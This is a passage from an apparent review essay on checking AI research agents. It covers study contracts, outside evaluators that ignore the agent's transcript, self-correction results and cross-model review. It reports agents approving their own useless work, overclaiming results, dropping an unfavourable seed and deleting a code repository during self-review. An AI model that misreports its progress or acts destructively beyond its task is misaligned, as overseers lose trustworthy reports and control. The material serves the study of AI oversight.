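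One objection is that a fixed plan would stop an agent from adapting to what it finds, which is much of the reason for using an agent. Waks and Glocker reply that the contract should fix the rules for making changes and leave the exact path open. A change outside those rules requires a formal amendment; otherwise, the producer must label the work exploratory and make a weaker claim. So far they have implemented only part of this, mainly the rules for retrying runs, and their software does not yet reliably block unsupported claims in ordinary use.

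### How a list of expected runs exposes the dropped seed

The list of expected runs comes from the approved plan and exists before the first run starts. When the producer reports its result, a program compares the list with the run log and with the numbers that went into the average. In this table, each row stands for a pair of runs, one with A and one with B:

| Seed | Planned | Finished | A's advantage (points) | In the average | Reason for exclusion |
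|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 3.0 | Yes | |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2.5 | Yes | |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1.9 | Yes | |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Yes | |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | −2.1 | No | None |

The rule requires every planned run to be in the average or have a reason for exclusion that the contract permits. Seed 5 meets neither condition, so the gate blocks the claim even if no one suspects the producer. A reviewer who saw only the first four results would find nothing wrong with them. If the producer restored the fifth result and still claimed that A is better, the contract's decision rule would block that claim too, because the interval for all five runs includes zero.

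If the fifth run had crashed, it would still be on the list as a failed run. *RINI* (2026), a study of language models, accounts for runs this way, reporting the planned, returned, excluded and included runs separately. A timeout counts as a failure instead of a low score, and a retry keeps its original place on the list.

*RINI* also doesn't allow a successful run from one model to fill a gap left by another. The same principle applies to seeds, so the list has to include each seed's number as well as the total. Otherwise the producer could replace seed 5 with seed 6 and still report five runs. If A won by 1.5 points on seed 6, the average would be 1.98.

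The program must compare the list with the runs in the average as well as with the log, because all five runs in the example finished and a check for unfinished runs would pass. The list must also come from the plan, not the producer's launch script, as the case from *Into the Unknown* showed.

Results also diverge from plans in real projects. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from The AI Scientist involving cross-validation, which tests a model by dividing the data into k parts and holding out each in turn. The plan called for several values of k. After later revisions the code effectively tested only one, but the resulting paper still described all of them. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues blame the fact that such systems store requirements as text in a long conversation, where an agent can lose track of them. AFS, the platform in *Research-Native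 by Construction*, guards against this by comparing a run's settings with the frozen plan before the run starts.

A gate can still fail to enforce the list. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents re-ran published finance studies under a grid of alternative analysis choices. The researchers had to discard the output of two grid stages because a gate had passed an incomplete grid.

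### The test on eight altered studies

Waks and Glocker tested the idea on eight study packages they wrote themselves. Each had a clean version and a version with one planted fault. A rule-based checker received the approved contract and the executed package, and applied the rule for that fault. It caught all eight faults and blocked none of the clean versions.

Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the same packages one at a time, without the contract. They flagged 104 of the 144 altered cases (18 models times eight packages). The other 40 were 32 abstentions and eight technical failures, so no judge called an altered package clean. On the clean versions, the judges raised only one false alarm but abstained 63 times. A pipeline that held work back whenever the judge abstained would delay much of the sound work.

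The judges did well on six faults and very badly on two:

| Planted fault | Judges that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Executed configuration does not match the approved one | 18 |
| Methods got different seeds, budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| Claim about outside settings rests only on internal evidence | 17 |
| List of files for reconstructing the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Workload changed from the approved one | 16 |
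| File does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| Required metric file is missing | 1 |

The first six faults left a contradiction inside the package, such as two fingerprints that should have matched. In the last two, something was missing, and a judge without the contract may not know that it should have been there. Waks and Glocker illustrate this with one package and two possible contracts. The package lacks file X, which the first contract requires and the second makes optional. A reviewer who sees only the package has the same information in both cases, so even a more capable model couldn't reliably tell which contract applies.

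The judges' instructions may also have lowered the last two counts. The prompt listed an undeclared data split and a missing metric file among the faults to look for, but it also told judges not to treat missing evidence as evidence of a defect, and to abstain if the package contained too little information.

Waks and Glocker caution that the comparison between rules and judgment was unfair, because the checker had the contract and the rule for the relevant fault, while the judges had neither the contract nor any hint about which fault to expect. A language model with the contract might have caught all eight. They propose a test that gives the checker and the judges the same information but have not run it. Eight homemade pairs also can't establish an error rate. The result is still a good reason to give a checker the approved plan, whether the checker is a program or a model.

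### An evaluator that does not read the transcript

Records can also replace the producer's own account of its progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, designed an evaluator for agents that work in repeated cycles over long periods. It runs as a separate process and reads databases, web analytics, the code's version history and append-only ledgers, but never the agent's transcript. If the measures that matter have not moved and the agent has no other valid evidence, the evaluator writes a rejection, which the agent must read before its next cycle.

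The idea came from a web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent judged its own work and approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits were flat or zero.

Park and Choi then ran a controlled test in which an agent edited a sign-up page to get more simulated users to sign up. Only the evaluator that accepted or rejected the agent's changes varied. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The simulation ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. The starting page averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

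| Evaluator | What it used | Accepted changes that did not help | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | Page files, edits and its own past verdicts | 44% | 86.7 |
| Separate evaluator | Measured sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes were useless or harmful. The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one cycle it accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits as a sensible change, and sign-ups fell by 23. The model could see the page but not how the simulated users would respond to it.

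In a second task, success depended on requirements that the judge could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps. On this task, the same model accepted no unhelpful changes and did as well as the separate evaluator. Its errors on the first task therefore seem to come more from missing evidence than from poor judgment. The study is a pilot with one agent model and three runs per evaluator, and the size of the gap depends on how Park and Choi programmed the simulated users.

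Most reproducibility claims resemble the second task, because the result files and logs contain much of the evidence. A language model that can read them may do as well as a fixed rule. Like the test on altered studies, this pilot is stronger evidence for using records than for replacing the reviewer with rules.

### Complete records of an invalid study

A claim can have a complete record and still be wrong because the study is badly designed. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that their contracts test whether a study followed its approved plan, not whether the result is true. If the contract specified the wrong data split, a study that used that split would pass. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for checking how evidence supports scientific claims, but its guarantees also do not establish that the measurements are accurate or that the chosen standards are adequate.

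In an example from Rasheed and colleagues, the AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the paper still claimed better training efficiency. Execution logs could confirm these figures, but the logs would not show why higher accuracy with more computation should count as efficiency.

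A study contract could have blocked this claim if it had named computing cost as the metric. A person would then have judged the metric when approving the plan, before anyone knew the result, so nobody could have chosen it to suit the outcome. But someone would still have had to choose the right metric. Rasheed and colleagues instead suggest storing every link between a claim and its evidence, along with a score for how strongly the evidence supports the claim. In their worked example, the scores come from a method that estimates whether one text implies another, so the approach still relies on a fallible judgment about meaning.

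A rule can also be worse than a reviewer. In Park and Choi's test, the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email address. By the separate evaluator's measure, this was an improvement because sign-ups rose. The model judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. Rules can also encourage the wrong research. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent rewarded for claims that pass might propose narrow, trivial studies. They propose testing for this by fixing a worthwhile task in advance and measuring scientific value separately.

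The records may be false. An agent could log a real run in MLflow that contains made-up data, like the synthetic results in *MLR-Bench*, even if, as Chen argues, it can't fake a run identifier without logging a run. Such a run could finish, produce every file and report metrics within the allowed range. Waks and Glocker's approach therefore depends on collecting the records through a channel that stops the producer from rewriting them, but this protects a record only after the run has produced it.

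### Checks that reject valid work

In an automated pipeline, an agent may also write the checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. For each of 222 tasks, the researchers gave 19 models the instructions and environment and asked them to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects invalid ones. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated environment and repairing code. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

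Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall in the main comparison, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones.

Suppose those rates applied to 100 research claims, 30 of which are wrong. The check would catch about 28 of the wrong claims and pass two. It would also block about 23 of the 70 sound ones and pass 47. The verifier gain would be impressive, at about 26 points, but the check would block a third of the sound work.

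Most false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In one banking task, the program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Similarly, a research check that expected a file named "seed_5" would wrongly report a missing run if the producer had saved the same results as "run_5".

The agents had tested their programs before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs in detail. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule already allowed. For the other eight, the agent submitted the program without ever having seen it accept a complete valid solution.

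Checks written for established benchmarks fail too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of confirmed faults in the original materials. In 35 of the dropped tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, which is the same kind of error as marking an experiment complete when it never ran.

Defenders of rules can reply that VerifierBench doesn't test research claims. Many of its tasks have several valid solutions, while checking that an average includes five named runs requires much less interpretation. People can also write and test such a check once and reuse it across studies. This argument holds for counts, identifiers and arithmetic. It is weaker if an agent writes a new check for every study, or if researchers could reasonably have done the analysis in several ways.

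Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a check to an actual requirement, and testing the check on valid solutions that differ from the expected one. They have not measured how much this helps. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent system that chooses and works on open research problems, uses a different safeguard. A new agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the proposed check would accept, and the check fails the audit if the agent succeeds. This replaces human approval of the check, but it tests only for false acceptances. A check that rejected everything would pass, so the audit would also need to confirm that the check accepts solutions known to be valid.

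## The case for self-review

An agent that has just finished an experiment has information its files may not record, such as which approaches failed and why it changed a setting halfway through. Developers who prefer self-review argue that a capable agent can use this information to check its own work. A second agent has to reconstruct it from the files, which takes compute, and that agent may raise false alarms where the files are incomplete.

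In a variant of the five-seed example, the producer drops the fifth run because it loaded an outdated copy of the dataset. It reports the result as a four-seed average but doesn't record why it excluded the run. The producer could explain the exclusion immediately, but a new agent would find five result files and an unexplained average over only four of them, and would probably block the claim.

### What a second agent costs

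Splitting a task among agents can lose information that a single agent would keep. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts, with the same budget of thinking tokens (the text a model generates while it reasons) for both. The single agents did as well or better unless something degraded their use of the context. That exception matters for research because an agent can lose track of requirements over a long session.

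More agents also cost more. In the mathematics experiments of *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a team with separate roles solved more problems than a single agent, but its cost divided by accuracy was never lower than the single agent's.

False alarms also create extra work, because someone has to investigate each one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether programs met their written requirements. The models reviewed a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks and could not run any tests. They often rejected correct programs, and they made more mistakes when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Most checkers have to explain their objections, so this is a concern whenever code is reviewed without being run, whether by a separate checker or by the agent that produced it.

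### Early studies of self-correction

The first careful tests of self-review were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which the ICLR conference published in 2024, studied "intrinsic" self-correction, where the model gets no outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. Accuracy fell on both of the main tests, school mathematics problems and commonsense questions:

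| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7%. Repeated guessing on a multiple-choice test would account for some of that rise. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models mainly struggled to judge whether an answer was right, so their reviews changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

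Other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a writing test, earlier researchers had given the model fuller instructions for the review than for the first draft. With the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The lesson for a research pipeline is to give the producer the complete requirements before it starts.

The same experiments give little support to adding more agents. Debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems using nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

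### What newer models do

Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, mathematics and causal reasoning, again without outside feedback. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, but produced some large gains in others. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of its 230 correct ones, for a net gain of 25.5 points.

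Whether a review helps depends on how good the first answers are. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then:

(1 − a)r − ah

Suppose a review corrects 40% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right ones wrong. If 70% of the first answers are right, accuracy rises by 8.5 percentage points. If 95% are right, it falls by 2.75 points, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The same calculation applies to a separate checker if the producer adopts its corrections automatically, so a strong producer has less to gain from either kind of review.

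The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five review instructions on yes-or-no reading questions with 11 models, and every one lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, while forceful instructions to change the answer led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Telling a reviewer to assume the work is faulty could have a similar effect if the reviewer has no evidence to consult.

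Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found better results on tasks where answers are easy to check. One task, known as SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them is straightforward. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems:

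| Model | SAT, before and after review | BBEH multiple choice, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.8% of all answers and changed 13.3% from right to wrong. On SAT, it corrected 17.9% and changed none from right to wrong. Across the types of BBEH problem, the gain from self-correction tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Stav and colleagues treat that result as only indicative because language models rated how verifiable each type was.

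Checking that an average includes every planned run is like SAT. Deciding whether a conclusion is too broad is more like the other problems, where self-review is about as likely to spoil a good answer as to fix a bad one. Neither study tested the strongest agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Whether models defend their own work

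Even a capable model would be weak at self-review if it resisted corrections to its own writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) looked for such resistance in four mid-tier models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote responses to prompts with simple requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program identified drafts that broke a requirement, then confirmed that a small edit fixed the fault without breaking anything else.

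The model that wrote each draft decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept a proposed edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither knew that a program had verified the edit. Over 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test gave no sign that writers resist valid corrections more than outsiders do.

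Authors in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the outside models judging their drafts rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%, so the comparison partly measures how strict the outside models happened to be. Guey and Bougault also caution that their sample can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and that stronger models or less mechanical edits might give different results.

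Self-review requires a producer to find the faults in a paper as well as accept corrections. This test covered only accepting corrections, because the authors received a ready-made fix for a fault that a program had already found.

Judging a finished answer is closer to that task, and researchers had reported in earlier studies that models favor their own answers even when those answers are worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four of those studies with a better baseline. They tested 16 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT, on nine datasets ranging from mathematics and code to translation and news summaries.

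The new baseline separates favoritism from poor judgment. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and must then choose between its answer and a correct one. If it picks its own answer 50% of the time, it may be favoring itself, or it may not know which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the model's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. If the model picks that answer 45% of the time, only the remaining five percentage points could reflect a preference for its own work.

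Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the original measurements. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own.

Some bias remained, and it was often larger in more capable models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the remaining bias rose with each larger Qwen2.5 model, from 2.8 points for the smallest tested to 19.3 for the largest. The 19.3 figure is uncertain because the largest model got only 50 of the questions wrong, but the pattern suggests that self-preference may not disappear as models improve.

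These results weaken one argument for a separate checker, because much of the model's apparent bias toward its own work came from difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. They don't show that self-review is reliable, since a model that can't recognize a wrong answer will approve it no matter who wrote it.

### Better models and stale assumptions

If most of a producer's errors come from limited ability, developers might gain more from a better model than from extra agents. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) offer the largest body of evidence for this view in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times in eight fields, on tasks such as simulating molecules, identifying unknown ions and operating an atomic force microscope. They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two scaffolds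 (harnesses).

They then fitted a statistical model to predict success. The language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. These percentages are not shares of the total variation in outcomes.

The study doesn't test a checker, because neither scaffold had one. The two scaffolds differed only in format. In ReAct, the model wrote its reasoning and tool commands as one stream of text, and in the other it issued the commands in a structured format. A factor's share of variation also depends on how much the researchers varied it, and here they used three models of very different ability but two similar scaffolds. Adding a reviewer or a gate might have changed the results much more than switching scaffolds did, or not at all.

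Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffolds alone can't fix poor scientific reasoning. As a stronger intervention, they gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs, which helped on routine workflows. On the harder tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Supplying these steps is still different from using a checker, which looks at what the producer did and raises specific objections.

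Other findings from the study count against self-review. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs examined, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled these runs, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' on a sample of 25. Agents also did worse on subtasks that required validating a result than on those that required retrieving information or carrying out a procedure. An agent that ignores a contrary result while working may well ignore it again when reviewing the same session.

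Developers also have a practical reason not to make a checker permanent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context, the text it can take into account at once. Anthropic added context resets to its harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets became "dead weight". Anthropic concludes that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become outdated as models improve. Its evaluator for web applications also became unnecessary on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle alone.

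A research checker is harder to retire on this basis, because developers would need to plant known errors and count how many the producer catches without help. The errors that remain in better models' work may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li (2026) in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the stronger models' errors were deeper.

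### Self-review with an outside signal

The early failures came from models that could check their work only against their own judgment. A research agent can often run a test, reopen a result file or repeat a calculation, and the outcome doesn't depend on how confident the agent is.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured self-review under these conditions. Seven coding models worked on tasks from Terminal-Bench, which involves using a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing software faults. The agents could run their work at any time, and hidden tests then graded it. Without any instruction to verify, they solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the average change with four forms of self-review:

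| Form of self-review | Terminal-Bench (points) | SWE-bench (points) | Cost relative to no added review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 and 0.94 times |
| Reminders during the work (three versions) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Request to recheck, sent before the agent finishes | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 and 1.20 times |
| Rejection of the finished work (three versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |

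The first two rows are the best evidence for self-review. In most cases, a short instruction or reminder improved the average result while adding almost nothing to the cost, and sometimes it lowered the cost. The agents had room to improve because they rarely checked an edit before making the next one. Making them reopen finished work cost much more, and Zhang and colleagues advise against it because a cheap separate critic gave more improvement for its cost.

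Access to tools didn't guarantee a useful check. When an automated message asked agents to inspect their changes, they gained 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench. When it asked them to run the work and check it, they gained 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench but lost 0.5 on SWE-bench. Some agents ran the wrong test. DeepSeek V4-Flash, asked to speed up a database query, confirmed that the output was unchanged but missed the requirement on running time. Self-review can also damage good work. Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component the task needed, and the model failed, though it had passed the same task without the instruction.

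Even a correct result can mislead its author. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a position paper, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but its reasoning was faulty and broke down when conditions changed. A reviewer who checked only whether the result matched the simulation would have passed all eight.

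In the original five-seed example, a producer told to "make sure the result is correct" might re-run the analysis script, get 2.1 again, and miss the omitted run. If it were told to start from the plan, as the MatHarness Auditor would, it could find the omission without a second agent. But if it then decided that the fifth run was an outlier and still left it out, the review would again depend on the producer's opinion.

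## Whether a separate reviewer finds more errors than the author

A producer that starts from the plan can find a dropped seed without help, so a second agent is worth its cost only if it finds errors that the producer would miss. Comparing a producer with an outside reviewer is difficult because moving the review can change four things at once:

| What changes | In the five-seed example | Possible effect |
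|---|---|---|
| Session | The same model opens the files in a new session | It no longer has the reasoning that led it to drop the fifth run |
| Information | The reviewer gets the original plan but not the producer's explanation | It can spot a missing run, but may also block a justified exclusion |
| Model | A model from another developer does the review | It may not share the producer's blind spots |
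| Ability | The new model is also better at reviewing | It would find more errors in anyone's work |

If a stronger model from another developer finds the dropped seed in a new session with access to the plan, any of these four differences could be the reason. The pipeline's developer needs to know which one, because the remedies differ. A new session is easy to arrange. If ability matters, the developer could use the stronger model for every role. The developer has a reason to bring in a second company's model and send it confidential code only if the difference between models matters.

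### Ten ways to review the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested several of these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. It planted five errors in each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing part. Reviewers checked all 30 pieces three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the problems they reported to the planted errors by line number, keywords and error type.

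Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in four conditions. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, with or without the request that had produced it.

| Reviewer | Session | Original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | New | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | New | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
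| Opus 4.6 | New | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | New | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass | Same | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Fresh-session review, in which Opus 4.6 saw only the finished work, had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for self-review. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Self-review found 28.3% of the planted errors and fresh-session review found 27.1%. Fresh-session review had a higher F1 only because it raised fewer false alarms.

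That comparison changes both the session and the information the reviewer has, because the original conversation contains the request. When Opus 4.6 reviewed in a new session with the request included, its F1 was 23.8%, lower than for self-review. Song did not test that difference, but nothing here suggests that a new session helps on its own.

GPT-5.4 scored highest, though not significantly above fresh-session review by Opus 4.6. Only a second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from fresh-session review, and it did worse. The prompt for that pass included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not mentioned before, so the model may have repeated fewer of the errors it had already found.

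All of these scores are low, partly because the program counted a false alarm whenever a reviewer reported a real fault that Opus 4.6 had made by accident. But the program could also credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

### Two reviews instead of one

Song also combined reviews in pairs. One fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

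Song concludes that the experiment does not show whether the mixed pair did better because its two models differed or because GPT-5.4 is more capable. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus 4.6 reviews combined. On the 29 pieces for which no session had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that is not significant (−2.1 to 10.3). A developer could therefore have obtained most of the improvement by using GPT-5.4 twice.

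There is better evidence for model differences in which errors each reviewer found. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews caught, this is the share that both caught:

| Pair of reviews | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 self-review and Opus 4.6 fresh session | 59.9% |
| Two Opus 4.6 fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.6 fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Opus 4.6 fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

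Opus 4.6 found much the same errors in a new session, while a different model found a somewhat different set. Part of that difference arises because Gemini 2.5 Flash found few errors, which reduces the overlap between two reviewers. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Which reviewer did better also depended on the kind of work. On code, fresh-session review by Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%, and all six cross-model conditions beat all four Opus 4.6 conditions. Song did not test these differences for significance. If they held for research, an outside model would be more useful for checking a paper's text than for checking the code behind it.

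A second reviewer also raises false alarms, so counting only the errors it finds makes it look better than it is. In a typical fresh-session review, Opus 4.6 reported 4.5 problems per piece, of which 3.1 matched no planted error. Using a rough keyword count, Song attributes 9.4% of the false alarms in cross-model reviews to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Usually, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A research checker could block a sound paper in the same way if the producer used software released after the checker's training.

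### The earlier report on fresh sessions

The four Opus 4.6 conditions come from an earlier experiment that originally seemed to favor fresh sessions. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, expected them to help because Tsui (2026) had found that language models often fail to correct errors in their own output, yet correct the same errors when they appear to come from someone else. The first version of the report claimed that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives, and that it ranked first in all three runs. The revised version withdraws the claim about the ranking:

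| Review by Opus 4.6 | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| New session, with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second pass | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Fresh-session review ranked first only in run 1, the only run that the first version tested for significance. Song later excluded the third run of self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those findings may not be the model's own output.

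Fresh-session review is significantly better than self-review only if the excluded run is counted (p = 0.043). Without that run, the advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The exclusion seems justified, but a conclusion either way is weak when it depends on one unverifiable run. Even with the run excluded, a fresh session still beats a second pass in the same conversation, although the two tied in run 3.

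The remaining Opus 4.6 records are also incomplete. They contain no raw model output because another session copied the findings into structured files, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean. Both reports are preprints by one author and have not been peer reviewed. The first version of the earlier report attributed figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper, a mistake Song later found and corrected.

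Other problems affect the comparison between models. In run 1, Opus 4.6 wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 could have had access to the answer key, though none of its findings mentions it.

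Song also repeated the two-review comparison on existing data from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in language-model responses. Reviews by two different models found 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −1.2 to 2.2). The models were older and each review gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the main experiment.

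### Verifying answers within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared many more pairs of models. In the study, 37 open-weight models answered nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. Models then judged whether answers were correct, including their own, those of a related model (such as a larger one from the same family) and those of an unrelated model. The judging model received the problem and the proposed answer in a new prompt, so even a model that judged its own answer was doing fresh-session review, not self-review.

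Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain to predict what happens when one model keeps generating answers until another accepts one. They tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. A research pipeline works similarly if the producer has to revise its paper until the checker passes it.

Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of a model in the same family, and most from judging those of an unrelated model. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared models' answers by converting the text into numerical vectors, and found that models accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers were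 more similar to their own.

This is the clearest evidence that differences between models matter, though two other explanations could account for part of the pattern. One is that a verifier can add at most 10 points to a model that already answers 90% of problems correctly, but up to 50 points to one that answers half correctly. A strong model checking its own answers therefore has little room for gain, while its cross-family average includes answers from many weaker models.

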